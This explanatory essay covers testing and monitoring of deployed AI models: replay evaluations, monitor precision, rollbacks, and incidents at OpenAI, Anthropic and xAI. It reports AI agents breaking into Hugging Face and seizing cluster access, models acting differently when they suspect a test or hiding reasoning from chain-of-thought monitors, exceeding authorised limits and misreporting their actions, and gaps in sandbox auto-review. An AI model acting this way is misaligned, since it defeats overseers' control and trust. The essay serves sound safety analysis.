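The tests so far depend on someone choosing the right prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to avoid much of that choice. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, removes identifying details, and deletes the old model's last answer. The new model writes a replacement, and automatic graders check it for known faults and new kinds of misbehaviour. Because the prompts come from recent conversations, they have roughly the mix of topics that the new model will receive after release.

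OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release and compared them with what happened afterwards. For the other models, it made the predictions retrospectively. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, though the worst were off by about a factor of 10. The replay would also have revealed an unexpected fault in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search.

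OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also replaces only one answer per conversation, so the earlier turns still come from the old model and a user reacting to it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, longer replays did not noticeably improve the estimates. Replacing only one answer still looks like a weakness for sycophancy in particular, because a user might write quite different messages after ten turns of flattery from the new model.

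Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applied the method to agents. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redid the final turn of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. Another model simulated the tools so that no real system could be damaged. A monitor rated each attempt for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

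| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with flags at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Flags at level 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the two models were equally prone to serious misbehaviour, a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. By the formula above, reliably detecting a difference this size takes about 30,000 tasks per model. With 2,300 tasks, OpenAI would have expected about three flags for one model and one or two for the other, and would have learned almost nothing from them. The replay also gave a warning about Astra, which searched for login credentials more often than Sol did.

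It is less clear that Astra would behave as well outside the replay. Models now often suspect that they are being tested. When Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra for deception and sabotage at its highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 50.6% of samples. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass and then misbehave in use. Replays reduce this problem because the conversations are mostly real. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled as tests 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones and nearly all items in some conventional tests.

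The replay of coding tasks was not quite as convincing. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion covers only suspicions that the models wrote down. Astra also has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Because the monitor relied on the chain of thought to judge misbehaviour, some of the drop in flags might be misbehaviour that it missed.

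*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. It notes that Astra improved most on tests related to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company built one of its tests around that incident. The post argues that the gap between Sol and Astra was only two- or threefold in more realistic work settings. A gap of that size is still useful and is similar to the one in the replay.

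A separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggests that one line of a prompt can change results substantially. The institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out using it, Astra did so in 2 of 500. A developer that had tested only the second wording could have thought the problem was nearly solved.

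### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within authorised limits and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) adds, citing the Journal, that the model would continue with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when this might be unsafe, and that it did not always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken.

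The same model had improved by becoming less lazy. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult. A reward for finishing tasks could plausibly make a model both more persistent and more likely to exceed its limits, much as the reward for thumbs-up clicks had made ChatGPT more popular and more sycophantic. OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o affair that behavioural problems could block a launch, and this time they did so before any customer found the fault.

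OpenAI made the decision itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for this "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, also asked for independent oversight in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. The argument is somewhat persuasive because OpenAI's managers had overruled their own testers 17 months earlier.

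OpenAI could have tried a patch, such as an instruction to ask before using outside services, but it dropped the version and left GPT-6 Astra in place. Other work on the series continued, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. The next Astra model that the public received was GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation delayed an upgrade by weeks. That delay is minor compared with a rollback, which comes only after users have encountered the fault.

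A regression test can block a bad version but cannot produce a better one, so if a developer left its training unchanged, its next version would probably fail the same test. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. OpenAI would therefore need evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests.

A regression does not always stop a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may well have been milder. Both models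 had also become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and OpenAI responded by adjusting what they refuse. In each case the tests detected the regression, and people at OpenAI then had to decide whether it was too serious to accept.

### What a passed test implies about the next update

Developers update models all the time, and Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that passing tests cannot guarantee that a model is likely to stay well behaved after even a small, harmless update.

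The theorem concerns black-box tests, in which the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Given a list of forbidden prompt-answer pairs, a model is statically aligned if it never answers a listed prompt with its forbidden answer. It is robust to an update if this remains true after one training step on a particular dataset, whatever the size of the step. The theorem states that, under mild technical conditions, static alignment does not imply robustness, whatever the list or dataset. It also states that no black-box test can establish robustness, even with unlimited prompts.

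The reason is that different weights can produce identical outputs and yet respond differently to training. A toy model with two weights is enough to show this. Let the output be

w₂ × w₁ × input.

One version has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and another has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both multiply every input by 1, so nobody could tell them apart by asking them questions.

Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, and here that effect depends on the size of the other weight. Suppose a training step subtracts from each weight 0.01 times the other. In the first model, both weights fall from 1 to 0.99, so their product falls only to about 0.98. In the second, w₁ falls from 10 to 9.999 and w₂ falls to 0.1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0, so the output becomes zero for every input.

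Bakman and colleagues do this by multiplying the weights in one layer of a network by a matrix A and those in the next layer by A's inverse, so that the two cancel and the outputs stay the same. They choose A so that a single training step on the update data makes the network give a forbidden answer. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers hidden this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare weights.

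The proof assumes that a well-behaved network exists and then constructs a fragile one with the same outputs. This shows that such fragile networks are possible, not that ordinary training tends to produce them. The experiments have the same limitation, because the researchers deliberately trained language models to behave well before an update and badly after one step on unrelated, benign data. Those models passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, then failed badly after the step. Without an attacker, a model that fragile would arise only through extraordinarily bad luck.

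Milder versions of the problem occur without an attacker. Bakman and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour, especially when the new data differed from its earlier training data. Hossain and colleagues' small classifiers also became less reliable after routine retraining.

If a developer repeats the full set of tests after every update, the theorem loses most of its practical importance. The developer no longer relies on old results to judge a new model, and the right test question can now reveal a fault that the update has activated. A large company can afford this, since it takes a few tens of thousands of automatically graded answers per behaviour. A patch also needs the full set of tests, not only the test for the fault it was meant to fix, and a patched model may pass the standard tests while the fault remains.

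Retesting is harder when someone other than the developer updates the model. A customer may train a model further on its own documents, and anyone can do the same with a model whose weights are public. These users may not have the original tests or the money to run them. Bakman and colleagues also mention methods that adjust a model's weights while it is in use, which would leave the developer with no finished version to test.

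## How quickly can monitoring find a failure that no test covered?

Regression tests cover only the faults somebody has thought of, so developers have to find the rest in real use. Software can flag a bad answer within minutes, but developers have often taken weeks to recognise a fault and stop it. GPT-4o's flattery lasted only about four days, partly because it was so blatant that users complained at once. Some faults in Anthropic's model Claude lasted more than a month, and OpenAI staff saw early signs of trouble about six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the slower cases, much of the delay came after somebody had noticed a sign of the problem.

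### From a conversation to a decision

A developer first has to choose which conversations to monitor. With 100 million conversations a day, it might check all of them with a program that uses little computing power, but only a sample with a capable AI model, which uses much more. The program or model flags conversations that look wrong, and a person reads some of these to check whether the failure is real. If it seems to be part of a pattern, that person has to tell someone with the authority to act. Managers then decide whether to restrict, patch or roll back the model, and engineers carry out the decision.

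If a chatbot praises a hopeless plan to open a fourth yoghurt shop, an automatic check might flag the answer within seconds. A reviewer who reads it the next day will probably not raise an alarm, since every chatbot gives some bad answers. The reviewer will have a pattern to report only after finding similar praise for other hopeless plans, such as a café and a bookshop. Managers will then want to know how common the problem is and which recent change caused it. Rolling back the model also takes time, about a day in the case of GPT-4o.

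The earlier calculation for bad business plans works for any failure:

failures before removal = daily conversations × failure rate × days to detect and remove.

As an illustration with invented figures, take 100 million conversations a day, a failure in 1 of every 10,000, and four days from release to removal:

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 4 = 40,000.

Each extra day adds 10,000 failures and each extra hour about 400, so getting a decision from managers a day sooner prevents far more failures than making the automatic check an hour faster.

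A staged release can expose far fewer people to a failure before the developer finds it and rolls the model back. Suppose reviewers need 20 confirmed cases to call something a pattern, and the monitor reads 1% of all conversations and catches 90% of the failures among them. It then finds 9 of every 1,000 failures, so about 2,200 people get a bad answer before it finds the twentieth case. If the developer instead releases the model to 1% of users and reads all of their conversations, monitoring takes the same amount of computing but finds the twentieth case after about 22 failures. Finding 20 cases takes about five hours either way. If the decision and the rollback take another three days, the full release adds 30,000 failures and the staged release adds 300.

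### Why most flags can be wrong

That calculation assumes reviewers can easily pick out the 20 real cases, which they usually can't when a failure is rare. A monitor's recall is the share of real failures it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real failures. A monitor can have high recall but very low precision.

To see why, take an invented monitor with 90% recall that also wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a million conversations contain 100 failures, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, or 9,999. Its precision is

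90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%,

so more than 99% of its flags are false alarms. With 100 million conversations a day, it would produce about a million flags. If each took two minutes to read, the developer would need roughly 4,200 people reading flags for eight hours a day.

The developer could have a second AI model check the flags before any person sees them. If the second model had the same error rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, precision would rise to about 45% and recall would fall to 81%. But the same things are likely to mislead both models, so precision would probably rise less.

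Another option is to count the flags instead of reading them. In this example, the new fault would raise the daily count from 1,000,000 to 1,008,900. Chance alone would almost never produce a rise that large, but a school holiday or a big news story easily could, by changing what people talk to the chatbot about.

Real monitors can have far fewer false alarms than this. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can read. The monitor also caught every case that staff had reported on their own. This is encouraging but weak evidence about recall, because staff can report only the failures they notice.

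### Searching for users who become unhappy

A monitor for a known fault can look for particular words or actions. An unknown fault is harder to detect because nobody can tell the monitor what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to get around this by using people's reactions as a clue.

An AI judge searches past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. It then checks whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, and supports its diagnosis with quotes from the conversation. AI models then group the diagnoses to find common themes.

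Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one case, a user had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, and when the user questioned this, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete some data from a spreadsheet. ChatGPT guessed what the user meant, and the program deleted entire rows. A test before release could easily have missed this mistake, because it became clear only when the user ran the program and complained.

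The judges also found patterns that no single answer would reveal. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether it should continue, instead of doing the next step. One such question is harmless, but the user eventually told it to stop.

A doubled failure rate is a useful clue, but most alarms would still be false. If the failure rate in these conversations rose from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the invented monitor's precision would rise from 0.9% to only about 1.8%. The judges therefore have to be much more accurate than that monitor, and better models seem to help. Sheahan compared three OpenAI models as judges and found that GPT-5 did best, followed by o3 and then o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at judging how serious they were. OpenAI had released o1 only about a year earlier, and Sheahan concludes that it was not capable enough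 for this work.

The comparison probably makes all three judges look more precise than they would be in use, because OpenAI deliberately gave the test set a larger share of bad behaviour than real conversations have. If half the conversations in a test were failures, 99% of the invented monitor's flags would be correct, compared with under 1% when failures are rare.

OpenAI checked the method by applying it to conversations with different models. The judges' results showed that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, which matched what users and OpenAI already thought. The method can therefore detect real differences between models. It is less clear how soon it would detect a new fault, because the study used past conversations and did not measure how long detection took.

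A search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens will probably miss sycophancy. Someone who is told that their yoghurt shop is a bold idea is likely to leave in a good mood, while someone who is told about the three closed shops may leave upset. The search will therefore tend to select the honest conversation, which the judge may correctly decide was fine, and skip the flattering one. Some flattered users do become unhappy when the shop fails, but that could be a year later, and they may not mention it to the chatbot.

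OpenAI says it does not train models to improve users' moods, so measuring mood does not repeat the mistake with thumbs-up clicks. But both measures look good when users are pleased, so both can miss flattery. To find it, a developer would also need judges to read a random sample of conversations, including those of happy users.

### What people who run monitors say they lack

People who work on monitoring have raised similar concerns. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops on AI systems in use, with more than 250 participants. Some participants asked how to monitor manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy. Another noted that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy, so the responses come mostly from the same users that a search for bad moods would find.

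In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) combine the workshop discussions with a review of 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six kinds, covering whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what large-scale effects it has. Interaction with people came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which they take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. Sycophancy belongs mainly in this category.

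Everyone seemed to agree that monitoring is necessary, but no trusted standards exist for it. Companies often do not know what to measure, what counts as normal, or how large a change should prompt a response. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Reviewers struggle to keep up as use grows, and a system that runs on many computers may scatter its records among them. Developers often lack correct answers to compare the system's output with, or get them only after a long delay. Privacy also seriously limits monitoring, since it can mean reading chatbot conversations that users want kept private.

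Rao and colleagues mostly collected opinions and did not measure how much each problem slows detection. Their review ends in June 2025, so some of it is out of date, especially on what automatic judges can do. But that same summer Anthropic encountered several of the problems they list.

### Why Anthropic was slow to find faults in Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The investigation found three overlapping faults, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

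The earliest failure began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The software also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the earlier ones, so some people repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing.

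Changes on 25 and 26 August caused two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. Anthropic had patched a related problem in December 2024. It removed the patch in August because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause, but the patch had been hiding a deeper fault.

Anthropic had tested its changes and tried them on small groups of users first, but its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the rise with the change to the servers, which had seemed routine. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation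 by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, shows that the company had identified all the causes and deployed a remedy for each by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. Six months later it had similar trouble with Claude Code, its coding tool, as it describes in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Early complaints again looked like normal variation, and neither tests nor everyday use by Anthropic's own staff reproduced the problems at first. This time the causes were three changes to the product:

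- On 4 March 2026 Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning that Claude does before it answers, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to make a new model less wordy, and this made its coding worse.

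The table shows how long the main faults from both periods lasted before Anthropic first deployed a fix or reversed the change.

| Fault | Began | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Thai or Chinese characters in English answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Likely words discarded (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9–10 |
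| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning lost | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The longest delay came mostly from deciding to reverse a known change. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic knew that it had reduced the default reasoning. It first tried to make the setting easier to find and change, but most users kept the default, and the company reversed its decision only after more complaints. The delay in fixing the lost reasoning was more technical. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

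Anthropic found the problem with the system prompt quickly, probably because it was already investigating complaints. Several weeks of testing before the release had shown no harm. When engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed that an instruction added to fix wordiness had caused a new fault, lowering performance by 3%.

Better training could not have prevented most of these failures, because in 2025 the model's weights were fine and the faults were in the software that ran them. A developer therefore needs monitoring however good its training is. But Anthropic's experience gives less support for relying on monitoring alone. The company has skilled engineers and millions of users, yet it took a month to fix a fault that affected up to 16% of requests. A fault in 1 of every 10,000 conversations would be much harder to notice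 from complaints.

### Monitoring that can stop a task

Reviewing a finished conversation can protect later users but not the person who was in it. This is often enough when the failure is flattery, because someone who gets bad advice about a yoghurt shop usually has days or weeks to reconsider. But an agent can delete a company's files in its first minute of work, and a review after the session would be too late to save them. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents, for example, reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end.

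Some monitoring therefore takes place before an action runs. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect, and must request permission to act outside it. In OpenAI's Auto-review setting, a separate Codex agent evaluates each request. It considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effects, and can block the action. OpenAI uses a separate agent because the main one is under pressure to complete the user's task and may treat the permission check as another obstacle.

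OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for this setting, warns that the reviewing agent evaluates an action only when the main agent requests permission to cross a boundary. It does not review damage the main agent does inside the sandbox, or an escape made without requesting permission. The reviewer can also make mistakes, especially in unusual situations or when someone tries to deceive it. OpenAI tells users to combine the reviewer with other monitoring and a well-designed sandbox.

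False alarms also do more harm when a monitor can interrupt. In a review after the fact, a false alarm wastes two minutes of a reviewer's time, but a live check can stop a customer's work. If the invented monitor held back every answer it flagged, it would interrupt about a million good conversations a day. A developer will probably set a live check to flag less, which will make it miss more real failures. Live checks are therefore most practical for a small number of clearly dangerous actions, and much less suitable for flattery, which can occur in almost any answer and seldom needs stopping within seconds.

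### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had several warnings beforehand. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
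| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
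| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that connects its agents with the break-in |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Staff investigated it and correctly traced the activity to agents in one of the tests, but OpenAI let the test continue. The leaders in charge of responding to the next alert on 5 July did not realise how significant the agents' messages to each other were. A more sensitive monitor might not have helped, because the main problem was what people did with the information.

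The response on 19 July was faster, but staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and stopping the tests could not undo the copying of private data.

OpenAI was already monitoring its models' chain of thought during most internal coding work and many training runs, but not during these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

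This estimate is plausible but probably somewhat generous. It concerns OpenAI's system in late August, not the one in early July. For its review of the incident, OpenAI had also used the investigation's findings to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour. The company does not say how much that work contributed to the current system. A monitor usually does well on a failure that its designers have just studied, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how quickly OpenAI would detect an unfamiliar one. A day's warning would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the test despite a two-week lead.

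Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any time of day and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

The 30-minute rule matters mainly because it changes what happens when people are unsure about an alert. Before, a test continued until someone decided to stop it, and now it should stop unless someone can show that the alert is wrong. If OpenAI had applied the rule on 27 June and rated the alert as severe, staff would have had to pause the test, because they had found that the alert was real. But the rule works only if there are few false alarms. A team can investigate seven alerts a day within half an hour each. With thousands,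 either most of the company's research would stop or people would learn to ignore the alerts.

OpenAI ran these tests without the monitors and, as in many of its safety tests, without the system prompt and surrounding tools that it uses in its products. It later built a test of how often models attack computer systems outside their assigned task. In early experiments, adding the production system prompt and tools could reduce such behaviour more than 100-fold. OpenAI also ran Auto-review on a set of the agents' recorded work from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

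The 100-fold reduction comes from OpenAI's own test, which it built around this one incident, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. But it shows how much a developer can gain by lowering the failure rate instead of the response time. In the earlier example with 40,000 failures, a 100-fold lower rate would leave 400. To get the same result from speed alone, the developer would have to complete the removal less than an hour after release, instead of four days after. OpenAI's new rules allow about an hour between finding a serious problem and pausing it, not counting the time before a monitor finds it.

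OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, at a "significant compute cost". OpenAI still calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. That is sensible because Astra's written reasoning has become less revealing. The new monitoring doesn't cover conversations in which the model uses no tools, such as an ordinary one about a yoghurt shop.

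## What can a rollback undo, and what can it not?

After a monitor finds a serious fault and managers decide to act, the developer needs a remedy that works. A rollback, the obvious remedy, worked well for xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025, but it would have done nothing for the companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered in 2026.

### The emergency measures

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapted the way security teams plan for break-ins to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. They sort the available measures into five groups:

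- Restrict users, by banning some people or by keeping access only for an approved list.
- Limit how much people use the model, for instance with a cap on prompts per hour.
- Restrict what the model can do, by filtering its answers, resetting long conversations or further training it to avoid a dangerous subject.
- Restrict what people use it for, by forbidding high-stakes applications or cutting off tools such as web browsing.
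- Shut it down, which can mean withdrawing it from the market, turning off the computers or deleting it.

A developer can combine these measures, and the mild ones are sometimes enough. Resetting long conversations, for instance, might reduce sycophancy. In the earlier example of a chatbot that sometimes gives in when a user pushes, resetting the conversation after five pushes instead of 20 would cut the risk from 33% to about 10%.

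O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which fixes the cause. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer can close that person's account at once. But if the design is already circulating, containment has failed, and the developer can only prevent future cases.

Much of their advice is about preparation. A developer should decide in advance what evidence will trigger which measure and who can order it. Its contracts should allow it to withdraw a model, and customers in areas such as health care need a fallback, such as an older model, other software or human staff. In one of their invented scenarios, a model begins hijacking other users' requests at night while the chief executive is asleep. The team on duty shuts the model down under a plan that already authorizes it to do so.

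They also expected companies to hesitate to withdraw a model. Withdrawal breaks the products customers have built on the model, loses the developer money, damages its reputation, and helps less careful competitors. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either by then. Some failures also do their damage before people can meet to decide on a response. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour.

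Developers have since adopted several of these measures, though it's hard to know how much the report influenced them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API, and names a replacement, but reserves the right to move faster for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a working approved list, which has given vetted security specialists two levels of access to models for defensive work since August 2026. OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which also assigns responsibilities in advance, only after the Hugging Face break-in.

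O'Brien and colleagues did not think any of this could replace prevention, which they called "the best cure". They worried that competition would tempt companies to play down risks before release and then rely too much on emergency measures.

### Grok, where a rollback mostly worked

A rollback removes a fault completely if the developer controls every copy of the model, users can switch to a version without the fault, and the harm stops when the developer withdraws the faulty version. Grok came close to meeting all of these conditions.

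Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began to post antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without any prompting, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had changed some of the code that feeds into Grok and accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Staff noticed the offensive posts the next morning and started to investigate. xAI temporarily disabled Grok at about 3 pm, 16 hours after the update went live. So Grok probably kept posting for at least three hours after xAI knew something was wrong.

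Engineers ran experiments on the instructions and identified three lines as the main causes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and echo any hate speech already in the conversation. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

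This was about as easy as a rollback gets. xAI could switch off the systems Grok ran on, it still had the previous day's instructions, and people could use X without a chatbot for a few hours. Stopping Grok prevented it from posting more, but people had already read and copied its earlier posts.

xAI's explanation is less reassuring about Grok itself. Many people are told to be blunt and engaging at work without going on to praise Hitler. On 9 July Musk gave a broader diagnosis, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and deleting three lines of instructions would not by itself make a model less compliant. xAI removed the trigger quickly, but its statement gives little reason to think that another badly worded instruction could not cause similar behaviour.

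### Copies that nobody can recall

xAI could switch Grok off because it controlled the system. A developer that has published a model's weights can take down its own download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there.

Suppose the chatbot that praises yoghurt shops were one of these models. The developer could publish a franker version and urge everyone to update. Many companies would probably do so, as they do with other software, but other people would never hear about the new version. Users could also keep the old version if they liked the flattery, or remove a filter or system prompt they disliked.

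Cloud companies could partly fill the gap. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large AI services run in these companies' data centres, so the companies could help to detect a harmful service and shut it down. That might work against a business with a million users, but it would do little about a person running a small model on their own machine.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model any more than a published one. Unauthorised use is less serious if the model stays on the developer's computers. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had restricted. A developer can end such access after discovering it, but can't take back what the intruders have already learned from the model.

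A leak at one developer can also harm another. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the weights of a powerful model leak, and people use the model to devise prompts that defeat the filters on a competitor's model. The competitor cannot patch the vulnerabilities fast enough and has to withdraw its product.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up rollback, so it has to rely mostly on preventive training and tests before release. There are still good reasons to publish weights. These include letting outside researchers study the model's risks and letting users keep a model that nobody can take away from them.

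### Users who would not leave GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The removal was not a response to an emergency, but it is the best available test of whether users will accept losing a model they like.

Many users objected when OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately. Some people had lost a tool their work depended on. Others felt they had lost a companion, and one user wrote in a post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Altman promised to bring the model back and called its sudden removal a mistake. It had returned by 13 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

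OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It used their comments to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier style. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because these improvements were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That is about 800,000 people if the share applies to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in the autumn. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

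OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in a day, but the removal took almost eight months. When it eventually withdrew the model, it did so in stages. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still use two versions from 2024 through the API until 14 January 2027.

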